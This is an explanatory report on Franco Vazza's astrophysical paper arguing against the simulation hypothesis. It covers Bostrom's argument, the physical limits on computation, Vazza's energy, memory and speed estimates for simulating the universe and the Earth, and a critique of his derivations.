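# Vazza's astrophysical case against the simulation hypothesis

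## The simulation argument and the physical cost of computing

*Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* is a paper by Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, published in *Frontiers in Physics* on 17 April 2025. It examines the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. Vazza concludes that no universe with the same physics as ours could simulate ours, however advanced its technology. He bases this on estimates of the information, energy and computing time needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth, and the Earth in coarser detail.

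Doubts about whether the world is real are old, and Vazza names Descartes and Berkeley as forerunners of the simulation hypothesis. The modern discussion mostly starts from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Vazza cites it as the usual reference for the hypothesis, although Bostrom defended a weaker claim than that we live in a simulation.

### Bostrom's argument

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), Bostrom argued that at least one of these propositions is true:

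1. Humankind will very probably die out before it becomes "posthuman".
2. Hardly any posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of simulations of its own evolutionary past.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

A posthuman civilisation, in Bostrom's sense, has acquired most of the technology that known physics and the available materials and energy allow. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, uses the plainer term "technological maturity". The argument concerns ancestor simulations, which are detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom assumes that a computer could be conscious if it copied the workings of a brain finely enough, for instance at the level of single synapses.

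Bostrom's simulation argument concludes that at least one of three propositions is true, while the simulation hypothesis is proposition 3 alone. Someone who expects every civilisation to destroy itself can therefore accept the argument and reject the hypothesis, as Bostrom (2025) also notes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. There he gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure; in 2003 he had suggested dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three propositions. Popular versions tend to omit the distinction between the argument and the hypothesis. Elon Musk has put the odds that we live in base reality at one in billions, but *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) points out that such confidence fits Bostrom's position only if one has already ruled out propositions 1 and 2.

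The core of the argument is a headcount. Let f_sim be the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations. Then

f_sim = f_P·N / (f_P·N + 1)

where f_P is the share of civilisations that reach technological maturity and N is the average number of ancestor simulations that a mature civilisation runs, counting the ones that run none. Bostrom's original has one more symbol, H, for the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it matures (he writes both N and H with a bar, to mark averages). H multiplies every term, top and bottom, and so cancels. What remains is a comparison of histories: for each real one there are f_P·N simulated ones.

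Even if few civilisations mature, most people are simulated if the mature ones run enough simulations. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred matures. If the mature ones run 100 simulations each, f_P·N is 1 and half of all people are simulated. At 10,000 simulations each, the fraction is 100/101, or 99%, and at a million it is 99.99%.

Bostrom then splits N into f_I, the share of mature civilisations that are interested in ancestor simulations, and N_I, the average number of simulations those interested civilisations run. If N_I is a million, f_sim stays under 1% only when fewer than about one civilisation in a hundred million both matures and becomes interested. So if N_I is enormous, either f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one, which are Bostrom's three propositions.

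To get from a fraction to a belief, Bostrom needs a further premise, which he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no evidence about which group we belong to, our confidence that we are simulated should be x. He compares this to carrying a stretch of "junk" DNA that has no visible effects. Someone who knows that 90% of people carry it, and who hasn't been tested, should be 90% confident of carrying it.

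In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) themselves reported a flaw in the formula. H cancels only if civilisations that mature have had, by then, about as many people as civilisations that never do. If one civilisation lasts for a trillion lives without maturing, and another matures after a billion lives and runs 100 simulations of its past, the formula gives f_sim as 98%, but a direct count gives 9%. Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor (they show that a limit of a million is strict enough). The second counts only people at our own point in history, such as those born around the time of the first one-megahertz processor, since their number should not vary wildly from one history to another. A later paper, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, tries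 to correct mistakes in both repairs and concludes that the corrected arguments are much less impressive than they first seemed. This has little bearing on Vazza's case, because his physics concerns a different part of the formula.

That part is N_I. Bostrom had an empirical reason for thinking it enormous. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of the computation it can do in one second, if it simulated brains in full but their surroundings only in as much detail as the inhabitants would notice. If simulations need vastly more resources than this, N_I might be small or zero. Vazza estimates the resources needed from limits on the heat a computer gives off, the information a region can hold, and the speed of computation.

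### Heat: the Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a machine must give off when it erases one bit:

Q = k_B·T·ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The reason lies in the reversibility of the basic laws of physics, under which two different states never merge into one. Erasure looks like a merger, because a memory cell that held either 0 or 1 ends up holding 0. The lost distinction has to survive somewhere, and it survives in the jostling of molecules nearby, as entropy and therefore as heat. (Vazza calls the relation Brillouin's inequality.)

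At room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased (*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, 2025). Erasing a one-terabyte drive at this limit would take about 23 billionths of a joule, roughly the energy a milligram of sand gains in falling two millimetres. The limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing the same drive at 3 kelvin would take about a hundredth as much energy.

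Real computers use far more energy than the Landauer limit. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that one operation in a modern 5-nanometre transistor uses about 10^-16 joules, some 35,000 times the limit at room temperature. Reaching the limit exactly would take an infinitely slow process, according to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025), though laboratory experiments have come very close. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), experimenters counted single electrons on silicon cells of the kind used in ordinary computer memory. They found that erasure used more energy than the limit even with effectively unlimited time, because the cells could not start out in thermal equilibrium. These inefficiencies do not affect an argument about what physics permits, as opposed to what engineers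 can build. Using the ideal limit underestimates the energy a simulation would need in practice.

The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for storing one or carrying out an operation. Reversible computing avoids erasure by keeping enough information at each step for the machine to run backwards. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way, with some extra memory. Correcting errors still requires erasing the faulty bits, which dissipates at least k_B·T·ln 2 of energy per bit.

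### Memory: the Bekenstein and holographic bounds

How much information can a physical object hold? If it has W distinguishable states, it can store log2 W bits, and entropy is a measure of the same W. A limit on entropy is thus a limit on memory. Jacob Bekenstein proposed such a limit in 1981, and in bits it reads

I = 2πER / (ħc·ln 2)

E is the total energy of the object, including the energy of its mass (mc²). R is the radius of the smallest sphere that can enclose it, c is the speed of light, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

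*The holographic principle* (Bousso, 2002) sets out the derivation as a thought experiment. A box of energy E and radius R is lowered slowly towards a black hole of radius b, with work extracted on the way, and is released when it almost touches the horizon. By then most of its energy has been extracted as work, so the hole gains only ER/2b, in Planck units (where c, ħ and the gravitational constant G all equal 1). A black hole's entropy is a quarter of the area of its horizon, and it rises by 4πb for each unit of energy added. The hole's entropy therefore rises by 2πER, whatever the hole's radius. Because the box's entropy is no longer visible from outside, the second law of thermodynamics holds only if the hole's entropy rises by at least as much as the box contained. The box's entropy therefore cannot have exceeded 2πER.

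For a one-kilogram object that fits inside a sphere of radius 10 centimetres, the bound is 2.6 × 10^42 bits. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei, so even storing one bit per nucleus would fall 17 orders of magnitude short of the bound.

Bekenstein's bound applies to complete objects whose own gravity is weak. Physicists still dispute its derivation, in part because radiation near the black hole's horizon would buoy up the box being lowered toward it, but Bousso reports that no realistic system is known for certain to break the bound. *Entropy applications in cosmology* (2026) similarly states that the bound does not hold in complete generality but does hold under further reasonable assumptions, such as a roughly spherical shape.

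The holographic bound leaves energy out. It depends only on the area A of the surface round a region:

I = A / (4·l_P²·ln 2)

The Planck length, l_P, is about 1.6 × 10^-33 centimetres, and its square is the Planck area. The formula gives a little over a third of a bit per Planck area, which physicists often round up to one. Leonard Susskind's argument for it again uses black holes. If a shell of extra matter collapses onto any stable, roughly spherical system inside the surface, with just enough matter to make a black hole of horizon area A, the black hole has entropy A/4 in Planck units. Total entropy cannot decrease, so the original system had at most this much entropy.

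For the same 10-centimetre sphere, the holographic bound is 1.7 × 10^68 bits, whatever is inside. That is 26 orders of magnitude above the Bekenstein bound for the one-kilogram object. The two bounds are equal only when the sphere holds as much mass as it can, which for this size is about 6.7 × 10^25 kilograms, or eleven times the mass of the Earth. The object is then a black hole, with R equal to 2GM/c², where M is the mass. Even a box containing two black holes falls short of the holographic bound unless the box is itself a black hole, as *Black hole entropy and the holographic principle* (2007) shows. The gap matters because Vazza sets the two bounds equal in his methods section.

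Bousso stresses that the area formula does not hold for every volume of space, and he gives realistic counterexamples. *Entropy applications in cosmology* adds that the formula is not sufficient for spacetimes with cosmological horizons. Physicists now more widely trust a version Bousso proposed in 1999, which limits the entropy on certain sheets of light rays leaving the surface rather than the entropy of the volume inside.

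### Speed: Lloyd's limit

Memory on its own computes nothing; bits have to change. In quantum mechanics a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), inferred that a computer with energy E can perform at most

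2E / (πħ) operations per second.

One kilogram of matter, with all of its mass counted as energy, could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors does not change the total, because each processor gets a smaller share of the energy and runs proportionally slower. Lloyd explains that ordinary laptops fall far short of this limit because almost all their energy is in the form of their particles' mass and because they use billions of electrons to register one bit.

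E here is the energy that the computer contains while it works, which it need not use up. Lloyd describes this energy as borrowed from a store such as a battery, put into the operation and then returned. The Landauer limit governs a separate quantity, the energy that the machine must give off as heat.

Lloyd described a hypothetical computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which could hold about 10^31 bits if all its matter turned into radiation at around 600 million kelvin. He then considered shrinking it until it became a black hole, the densest possible concentration of matter and information, with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. Its energy would not change, so it would still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, the same as the larger machine. But its memory would fall to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about what 4,800 one-terabyte drives hold. Each bit would therefore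 flip about 10^34 times a second, compared with 10^19 in the one-litre computer. A bit would take about as long to flip as a signal takes to travel round the black hole, which makes the computation entirely serial, whereas distant parts of the one-litre computer work largely independently.

It is doubtful that a black hole could compute anything useful. Someone would have to encode the input in the matter that forms the hole and read the answer from the faint radiation it emits as it evaporates. A one-kilogram hole would last about 10^-19 seconds. Reilly and Lloyd add that a black hole cannot discard its errors and performs far more operations over its lifetime than it has bits, so its error rate would have to stay below roughly one in 10^15 for a one-kilogram hole, and lower still for a heavier one. They consider the problem apparently intractable even for very small holes.

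Energy alone also does not justify Lloyd's limit. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) constructed theoretical systems whose ratio of clock speed to energy grows without limit as the computation gets longer. He argued that a limit on speed requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely a machine can store information and how quickly it can send it.

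## Vazza's three estimates: the universe, the Earth and a coarser Earth

Vazza starts from Landauer's maxim that "information is physical". A simulation has to run on a computer, which needs matter, power and time. If the base universe, the one that contains the computer, has the same physics as ours, then the same limits on heat, memory and speed apply to the simulators, however good their engineering. Vazza therefore asks only whether the simulators could have the resources to run the computation, and he does not need to look for glitches in the world around us. The one earlier physical test he singles out, by Beane, Davoudi and Savage, did look for a glitch. They asked whether a cubic grid underlying space would show up in the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays.

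For each estimate, Vazza applies the Bekenstein bound to the simulated system and takes the result as the memory a full simulation requires. He then multiplies the number of bits by the Landauer limit to get what he calls the encoding energy. He uses a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, that of today's cosmic microwave background. This choice favors the simulators, since a working computer would almost certainly run hotter and need more energy. He gives energies in ergs, and ten million ergs equal one joule.

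### The visible universe

The visible universe has a radius of 14.3 billion parsecs, or about 47 billion light years, and an average density of 8.5 × 10^-30 grams per cubic centimetre. Volume times density times c² gives its total energy, 2.7 × 10^78 erg. For this energy and radius, the Bekenstein bound is 3.5 × 10^124 bits. As a cross-check, Vazza estimates the entropy of a black hole with the same mass and gets 2.0 × 10^124. For comparison, he puts the raw data of Illustris-1, a large simulation of how galaxies form, at 1.6 × 10^13 bits.

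Encoding 3.5 × 10^124 bits at 2.7 kelvin takes 8.9 × 10^108 erg. That is about 3 × 10^30 times all the energy in the visible universe, so the simulators could not even store the starting data.

The shortfall is not peculiar to universes. Dividing the encoding energy E_I by the energy E that the object contains makes the object's mass cancel:

E_I / E = 2π·k_B·T·R / (ħc)

At 2.7 kelvin, fully encoding any object wider than about a quarter of a millimetre takes more energy than the object contains, and the ratio of encoding energy to the object's own energy grows in proportion to its radius. (Vazza's formula for this ratio uses the object's energy where its radius should be, which puts the threshold at a mass of 25 protons, at 1 kelvin.) A universe like ours therefore has far too little energy to encode another of the same size down to the Planck length, and Vazza calls such a simulation "physically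 impossible".

### The Earth

Simulators might leave out the distant galaxies. Vazza assumes that a planet is the smallest system they would have to model to reproduce the everyday world that people share. He says they could fake the experiences of the thousand or fewer astronauts who have left the planet and use modest extra resources to invent data for astronomers.

The Earth has a mass M of 5.97 × 10^27 grams and a radius R of 6.37 × 10^8 centimetres. The calculation then runs:

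- Energy contained: E = Mc² ≈ 5.4 × 10^48 erg.
- Information: 2πER ≈ 2.15 × 10^58 erg-centimetres, and ħc·ln 2 ≈ 2.19 × 10^-17 erg-centimetres. Dividing the one by the other gives 9.8 × 10^74 bits.
- Encoding energy: each bit costs about 2.6 × 10^-16 erg at 2.7 kelvin, so the total is about 2.6 × 10^59 erg.

To release that much energy, the simulators would have to convert the mass of about 140,000 Suns. Vazza compares this energy with his figure of 5.6 × 10^59 erg for the rest-mass energy of Palomar 2, a globular cluster of several hundred thousand stars. It is also close to the 3.1 × 10^59 erg needed to pull the Milky Way apart against its own gravity.

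This energy only sets up the starting state. Vazza says the simulators must dissipate roughly the same amount again at every time step. A simulation advances by replacing the present state with the next one, and if the machine overwrites its whole memory to do this, it erases every bit and must dissipate the Landauer minimum energy for each. He mentions reversible computing but holds that some erasure is unavoidable, because error correction requires it and because common logical operations merge different inputs into the same output (an AND gate returns 0 for three of its four possible inputs).

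Vazza estimates that the total would match the rest-mass energy of the Milky Way after about a million steps, but the mass he uses for the Galaxy gives a figure closer to nine million. Either number of steps covers very little simulated time. Vazza does not fix a time step for this case, but if each step lasts the 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds that light takes to cross a Planck length, nine million steps add up to about 5 × 10^-37 seconds.

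The smallest region that could hold the computer's 2.6 × 10^59 erg would be a black hole six times as wide as Jupiter. (The paper gives a size smaller than Jupiter's because of a power-of-ten error.) Vazza compares this with Anders Sandberg's 1999 study of planet-sized computers, which allowed for practical limits on cooling and communication and estimated that a machine the size of Jupiter could store about 10^47 bits. Simulating the full Earth would take about 10^28 times as many.

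Such a machine would also be much hotter than 2.7 kelvin, because matter falling into a black hole heats up, to around 10^7 kelvin by Vazza's estimate. The Landauer limit rises in proportion to temperature. He calculates that the simulation would need about ten million times more energy still, and that the computer would grow to a radius of 0.16 parsecs, or half a light year. His verdict on the full-resolution Earth is a little milder than his verdict on the universe. He calls it "practically impossible" because it would take a galaxy's worth of energy.

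### The low-resolution Earth

Nobody has measured anything at the Planck length, so the simulators could write the Planck length into the equations that physicists discover and still compute the world on a much coarser grid, with approximate rules for whatever happens below the grid spacing. Physicists routinely do this in their own simulations and call it subgrid modelling. Vazza therefore asks how coarse the grid could be before an experiment revealed it.

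A grid cannot represent a wave much shorter than its own spacing, and in quantum mechanics every particle has a wavelength, which shrinks as its energy rises. For a particle moving at nearly the speed of light, the wavelength is

λ = hc / E

where h is Planck's constant (2πħ). The most energetic particle that people have detected should therefore set the resolution. Vazza considers several candidates and passes over those that test only a small part of the planet:

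- Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider probe lengths of about 10^-16 centimetres, but only along a 27-kilometre ring at most 200 metres below the surface. The simulators could use a fine grid there and a coarse one everywhere else.
- The most energetic cosmic rays, at 10^20 electronvolts, correspond to about 10^-24 centimetres. They break up in the air, however, and so probe only the last hundred kilometres or so above the ground.
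- Seismic waves do reach the deep interior, but the best resolution they give there is on the order of a hundred kilometres.

A defender of the simulation hypothesis could thus accept all these measurements and still suppose that most of the Earth's volume is simulated very coarsely. Vazza responds with neutrinos, which interact so weakly that they can pass through the whole planet. The IceCube detector at the South Pole works best with neutrinos that arrive from the far side of the Earth, because the rock filters out unwanted signals. Vazza argues that if neutrinos come out of the Earth behaving as physics predicts, the simulation must resolve their wavelength all the way through.

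Vazza uses an energy of 10^17 electronvolts, based on a neutrino that the KM3NeT telescope recorded on the floor of the Mediterranean, off Sicily, in February 2023. It is still the most energetic neutrino ever detected. Distefano (2026), in *KM3-230213A*, gives a median estimate of about 2.2 × 10^17 electronvolts, with a 90% range from 7.2 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^18. Vazza's rounding makes the simulation easier, since the median energy would more than halve the wavelength and require nearly five times as many bits.

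At 10^17 electronvolts the wavelength is 1.2 × 10^-21 centimetres. Vazza thinks this is well below any length that matters to biology, so living things could develop normally in such a simulation. If some biological process depended on smaller lengths, the simulators would need a finer grid and more resources.

To turn the wavelength into a number of bits, he goes back to the holographic idea that information scales with area. He scales down the full-resolution figure by the ratio of a Planck area to a square one neutrino wavelength across:

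9.8 × 10^74 × (l_P / λ)² ≈ 1.65 × 10^51 bits

In Vazza's third estimate, the coarser Earth, the grid spacing is nearly a trillion times the Planck length, which reduces the memory needed by the square of that factor. Encoding the information at 2.7 kelvin takes 4.3 × 10^35 erg, about what the Sun radiates in two minutes.

| Simulated system | Smallest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Encoding energy at 2.7 K (erg) | For comparison |
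|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10^-33 | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^108 | Energy in the visible universe: 2.7 × 10^78 erg |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10^-33 | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^59 | Rest-mass energy of Palomar 2: 5.6 × 10^59 erg |
| Low-resolution Earth | 1.2 × 10^-21 | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^35 | Two minutes of sunlight |

Vazza grants that a fairly advanced civilisation might be able to use as much energy as the Sun emits in two minutes. Storing the data may also be feasible if the simulators can use a black hole. By his formula, a black hole with a radius of 1.3 millionths of a millimetre could hold the required 1.65 × 10^51 bits. Its mass would be 4.4 × 10^-13 solar masses, roughly that of a rocky asteroid 90 kilometres across, and it would take at least 10^35 seconds to evaporate, so it would last through the simulation. His case against the low-resolution Earth therefore depends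 on computing speed.

### Millions of years for one second

Vazza chooses a black hole because it is the fastest computer per bit that he can find in the literature. He reasons that if a black hole cannot run the simulation, no computer can. Lloyd had shown that when a machine uses all its memory, each bit can flip at a rate of roughly k_B·T/ħ, where T is the machine's temperature. The rate depends on temperature because temperature measures the energy available per bit, which limits how fast the bit can flip.

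Vazza calculates the computing speed at two temperatures. If a black hole of this mass is not taking in matter, he uses the temperature of its Hawking radiation (the faint glow by which black holes evaporate), which is 1.4 × 10^5 kelvin and allows 8 × 10^15 operations per bit per second. If it is taking in matter, he uses the temperature of the infalling material, 10^7 kelvin, and gets 5.6 × 10^17 operations per bit per second.

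Against this he sets the number of steps that the simulation needs. To follow the neutrino properly, it cannot advance by more than the time that light takes to cross one wavelength, which is 4.1 × 10^-32 seconds. One simulated second then contains about 2.4 × 10^31 steps. Even if each bit needs only a single operation per step, the computing time for one simulated second is:

- 4.2 × 10^13 seconds at the higher temperature, or about 1.3 million years (the paper has 14 million, a slip in the conversion)
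- 3 × 10^15 seconds at the lower temperature, or nearly 100 million years.

The delay would be even longer for someone waiting outside, because time runs more slowly near a black hole. Simulating a single human lifetime would take far longer than the current age of the universe.

Vazza estimates that the simulators would need between 1.1 × 10^73 and 9.4 × 10^74 erg per second to speed the simulation up to real time. At those rates the energy content of the visible universe would last between 48 minutes and three days, and all of it would have to pass through an object a few nanometres wide. He concludes that simulating even the coarsest Earth compatible with experiment is "entirely implausible for any purpose".

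### Parallel machines, quantum machines and longer steps

Using more processors, the usual fix for a slow program, wouldn't help here because Lloyd's limit on the total number of operations is the same however many processors share the work. Spreading the same mass over a larger volume allows more parallel work, but Vazza points out that it also lowers the number of operations per bit per second, which is highest for a black hole.

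Quantum computers can solve some problems in exponentially fewer steps than ordinary ones, but Vazza replies that his limits apply to them too. The bound on memory holds for any method of storage, and the bound on speed comes from quantum mechanics. A quantum computer might let the simulators reach these limits, but it could not exceed them.

He then relaxes the time step, which contributes most to the delay. He assumes that, for reasons beyond known physics, the simulated neutrinos would still travel correctly with much longer steps. The time step then cannot exceed the shortest interval anyone has measured directly in a laboratory, which he puts at about 10^-20 seconds. One simulated second would take from three minutes to three and a half hours to compute, so the simulation would still run hundreds or thousands of times slower than real time. The paper gives 40 seconds for the lower figure,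 but its own operation rates imply about 180.

Vazza estimates the power for this version at 10^44 to 10^47 erg per second. He admits that this is "not entirely impossible", since colliding clusters of galaxies release about 10^45 and the brightest quasars about 10^47. But he finds it impossible to feed such power steadily through a microscopic black hole. Of all the variants he computes, this one is the closest to feasible, and it requires exempting neutrinos from the time step on which his main argument depends.

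He also considers whether the holographic principle might be the wrong guide to how much information a region holds. If a region can hold more than the principle allows for its surface area, a full simulation would need more bits and be even harder to run. A more serious objection to his argument is that the principle gives only the maximum information a system could hold, and describing its actual behaviour might take far less. For example, Vazza had earlier found that 10^16 to 10^17 bits are enough to describe statistically how the large-scale web of galaxies evolves across the observable universe. But that description leaves out everything on smaller scales, and he thinks an error-free simulation of all scales would need much more. He considers it implausible that his totals could fall by several orders of magnitude.

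### A million imaginary universes

After assuming that the base universe has our physics, Vazza keeps the form of the physical laws but changes their constants to see what sort of universe could run the low-resolution Earth. He generated a million universes at random, varying six quantities: the gravitational constant, the mass of the proton, Boltzmann's constant, the speed of light, Planck's constant and the Hubble constant, which measures how fast a universe expands and so gives its age. Each could range over 20 orders of magnitude around its value in our universe (40 orders in the preprint). The simulation always needed 1.65 × 10^51 bits and ran on a black hole at its Hawking temperature.

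A universe passed if it met two conditions. First, the host had to compute one of our seconds within the same fraction of its own age as one second is of ours. That fraction is about 3 × 10^-18 in the simple cosmology Vazza uses for the exercise. Comparing fractions allows for the possibility that everything in another universe happens faster or slower.

The second condition was a reasonable power supply. Vazza chose one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor and a hundred to a thousand times what the best computing centres typically draw. To apply this limit to universes with different physical constants, he expressed it as the amount of matter converted into energy each second, which is 6.6 × 10^18 protons, or about 10^-33 of the Earth's mass.

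Many combinations passed, all with constants that differ from ours by orders of magnitude. Some of the constants had to change together. Faster light makes the black hole hotter and the computation quicker, which allows a larger Planck constant. The limit on power ties the speed of light to gravity. If light is ten times faster, gravity must be a thousand times stronger for the same proton mass. Most other pairs of constants showed no obvious relation.

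The search assumes that all of these universes contain intelligent beings interested in simulations, which Vazza calls a "very bold assumption". He doesn't try to work out which of these universes could form planets or support life. The search does show that his impossibility result depends on the values of our universe's constants. With the same laws but other constants, his formulas allow the low-resolution Earth to be simulated in real time using the relative power of a nuclear reactor.

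If the universe running the simulation has different laws of physics, Vazza thinks nothing can be calculated. He illustrates this with the 1980s video game Pac-Man. Conscious creatures inside the game would probably measure energy in Power Pellets, the dots that give Pac-Man temporary powers, and would have no idea of gravity or a third dimension. They might notice the graininess of their world and correctly guess that they live in a simulation. But even with all the evidence available to them, they could not learn anything about the machine running it or work out the physics of the universe outside.

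### The scope of the claim

Vazza says his results show "conclusively" that our reality cannot be a simulation made by future descendants, machines or any other intelligent beings in a universe exactly like the one we think we live in. He names this scenario after the film *The Matrix*. The simulation could still be running in a universe with the same laws but different constants, though he claims to constrain what those constants could be. In his view, science cannot test, even in theory, whether a universe with different laws or a different number of dimensions could simulate ours.

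Vazza makes one more exception, which applies even if the base universe is just like ours. A simulation might compute only the brain of the person reading his paper and supply everything else as a detailed hallucination. He sees no obvious limit on the computing this would take. He compares the scenario to the evil genius that Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything, and to Boltzmann brains, hypothetical minds that form by chance fluctuation, complete with false memories of a world. Physics is little use against such a scenario, he writes, because it relies on a reality outside the observer. He does not extend the exception to a simulation of many brains, since he holds that experiences which agree with one another require a consistent model of the Earth. In a footnote, however, he allows that even many brains might be simulated without one if all scientists were unconscious background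 characters, scripted to report fake measurements.

He kept to this position after other researchers published a commentary on the paper. He wrote on Mastodon that he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, and could not figure out how to test the solipsistic one (franco_vazza, 2026).

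## Whether the numbers follow from the physics

If simulators do have to compute the Earth's physics throughout, as Vazza assumes, his three conclusions depend on how he derives a grid spacing, a computing time and an energy requirement from a bound on memory. Several steps in those derivations fail, though correcting them sometimes makes the simulators' job harder. Figures below without a named source were calculated for this report from Vazza's inputs and standard constants.

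### A maximum used as a minimum

The Bekenstein bound is a maximum. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) uses it to cap the number of states a computer's memory can have, but Vazza treats it as the amount of information needed to simulate an object.

The Bekenstein bound for the Earth is 9.8 × 10^74 bits, or about 10^25 bits for each of the planet's roughly 10^50 atoms. Nearly all of that capacity is for states the Earth is never in. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, with all its matter turned into radiation, stores about eleven orders of magnitude fewer bits than its own Bekenstein bound allows, and ordinary matter has far fewer possible states than radiation. The entropy of iron at room temperature is about five bits per atom. Hotter material has more, so about 10^51 bits should be enough, in principle, to specify the state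 of every atom in the Earth.

Vazza replies that his totals could not plausibly fall by several orders of magnitude. His own summary of the cosmic web is 108 orders of magnitude below his figure for the universe, but he is right that this proves little, because the summary leaves out almost everything. Counting atoms is a better test, because it includes every atom and still lowers the figure for the full-resolution Earth by about 24 orders of magnitude. The larger figure would be needed only if matter had detail near the Planck length that a simulation could not leave out, and nobody has evidence of that.

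The estimate for the low-resolution Earth is much more plausible. Its 1.65 × 10^51 bits amount to between ten and thirty per atom, which is sensible for a simulation that tracks atoms. However, Vazza did not derive the figure by considering atoms, and his derivation has its own problem.

### From a wavelength to a number of bits

Vazza's full-resolution figure comes from the Bekenstein bound, which does not contain the Planck length. He then rescales the figure from Planck areas to squares one neutrino wavelength across, which would make sense only if it were a count of Planck areas. The confusion began when he set the Bekenstein bound equal to the holographic bound.

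Two more consistent methods give very different answers:

- The holographic bound for the Earth is 7 × 10^83 bits. Rescaling that figure to the neutrino's wavelength leaves about 10^60.
- A grid of cubes one wavelength across, filling the Earth with one bit in each, needs about 6 × 10^89.

Vazza's figure matches neither. Spread evenly through the planet, 1.65 × 10^51 bits would give one bit to each cube about 10^-8 centimetres wide, the size of an atom. That width is seven trillion times the wavelength he says the simulation must resolve. If the simulation needs a grid as fine as that wavelength everywhere, he has underestimated its memory by 38 orders of magnitude.

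### What the neutrino tests

Vazza chose neutrinos because they can cross the whole planet, but the KM3NeT neutrino behind his figure of 10^17 electronvolts arrived almost horizontally and did not pass through the Earth's interior. Distefano reports that its track pointed 0.6 degrees above the horizon and that it had passed through the equivalent of about 300 kilometres of water. A path through the Earth's centre is equivalent to at least 70,000 kilometres of water. Distefano adds that the Earth is largely opaque to neutrinos of this energy, so a nearly horizontal path made the detection easier. Vazza excluded cosmic rays because they probe only a thin layer near the surface, and his neutrino has the same limitation.

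The Earth's opacity to neutrinos has been measured at lower energies. In *Measurement of the multi-TeV neutrino cross section with IceCube using Earth absorption*, Aartsen, Ackermann and colleagues (2017) analysed 10,784 muons made by neutrinos that had come up through the Earth. They compared neutrinos on long paths through the planet with near-horizontal ones, few of which are absorbed. The long-path neutrinos were depleted, and the implied chance of a collision was 1.3 times the standard prediction, which agrees within the uncertainties. At 4 × 10^13 electronvolts, the Earth's diameter is one absorption length, so about 37% of neutrinos crossing it get through. *Measurement of the neutrino cross section across the TeV scale* (2026) gives the same energy.

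The IceCube measurement covers energies up to about 10^15 electronvolts, so any claim about 10^17 is an extrapolation. At high energies, the chance of a collision rises roughly as the 0.3 power of the energy, according to Aartsen and colleagues. Even at that slow rate, the Earth's diameter would be at least ten absorption lengths at 10^17 electronvolts, and fewer than one neutrino in 20,000 would get through.

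Tau neutrinos are a partial exception. *Inferring the neutral-current neutrino–nucleon cross section from IceCube data* (2026) confirms that absorption mostly happens when a neutrino turns into a charged particle. A tau neutrino turns into a tau particle, which can decay back into a tau neutrino and keep going. *Tau Neutrinos in the Next Decade* (2022) says this gives a detector on the far side of the Earth "some chance" of seeing them. This exception does not help Vazza with the event he cites, which arrived from above the horizon.

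A fairer choice would be 10^14 electronvolts, an energy at which IceCube has data and a fair share of neutrinos do cross the whole planet. The wavelength is then a thousand times longer, 1.2 × 10^-18 centimetres, and Vazza's method gives:

- 1.65 × 10^45 bits, a million times fewer
- a time step a thousand times longer
- a storage black hole a thousand times lighter, and therefore a thousand times hotter, so that each bit flips a thousand times faster.

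At the Hawking temperature, one simulated second takes about 95 years to compute instead of nearly 100 million years. The memory also drops to one bit for every 60,000 atoms, too little to describe the atoms individually. Vazza's rule depends on the neutrino's energy and not on the Earth's contents.

Simulating a neutrino also probably doesn't require cells as small as its wavelength. It would if the simulation represented the neutrino as a wave on a fixed grid, but physicists who simulate neutrinos crossing the Earth don't work that way. *New Physics with PeV Astrophysical Neutrino Beams* (2024) describes how a program called TauRunner does it. The program calculates the average depth of material that a neutrino of the given energy would cross before colliding, draws a random depth from the corresponding distribution, and moves the neutrino there in one step. If the neutrino is still inside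 the Earth, the program picks a type of collision at random, draws the energy lost, and repeats. It represents the Earth with a standard density profile, according to *Observing EeV neutrinos through the Earth* (2019), which introduced the program. *Neutrino propagation in the Earth and emerging charged leptons with nuPyProp* (2022) describes another program, which reduces its results to lookup tables. KM3NeT's physicists also used simulated collisions to estimate the energy of their neutrino, since the detector recorded only the muon it produced.

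These programs take the collision probabilities as given and reproduce only the statistics, and Vazza could object to this. But simulators would know the laws they had chosen, and physicists can check only the statistics, because quantum mechanics doesn't fix where a particular neutrino will collide. Vazza also allows approximate rules for whatever happens below the grid spacing.

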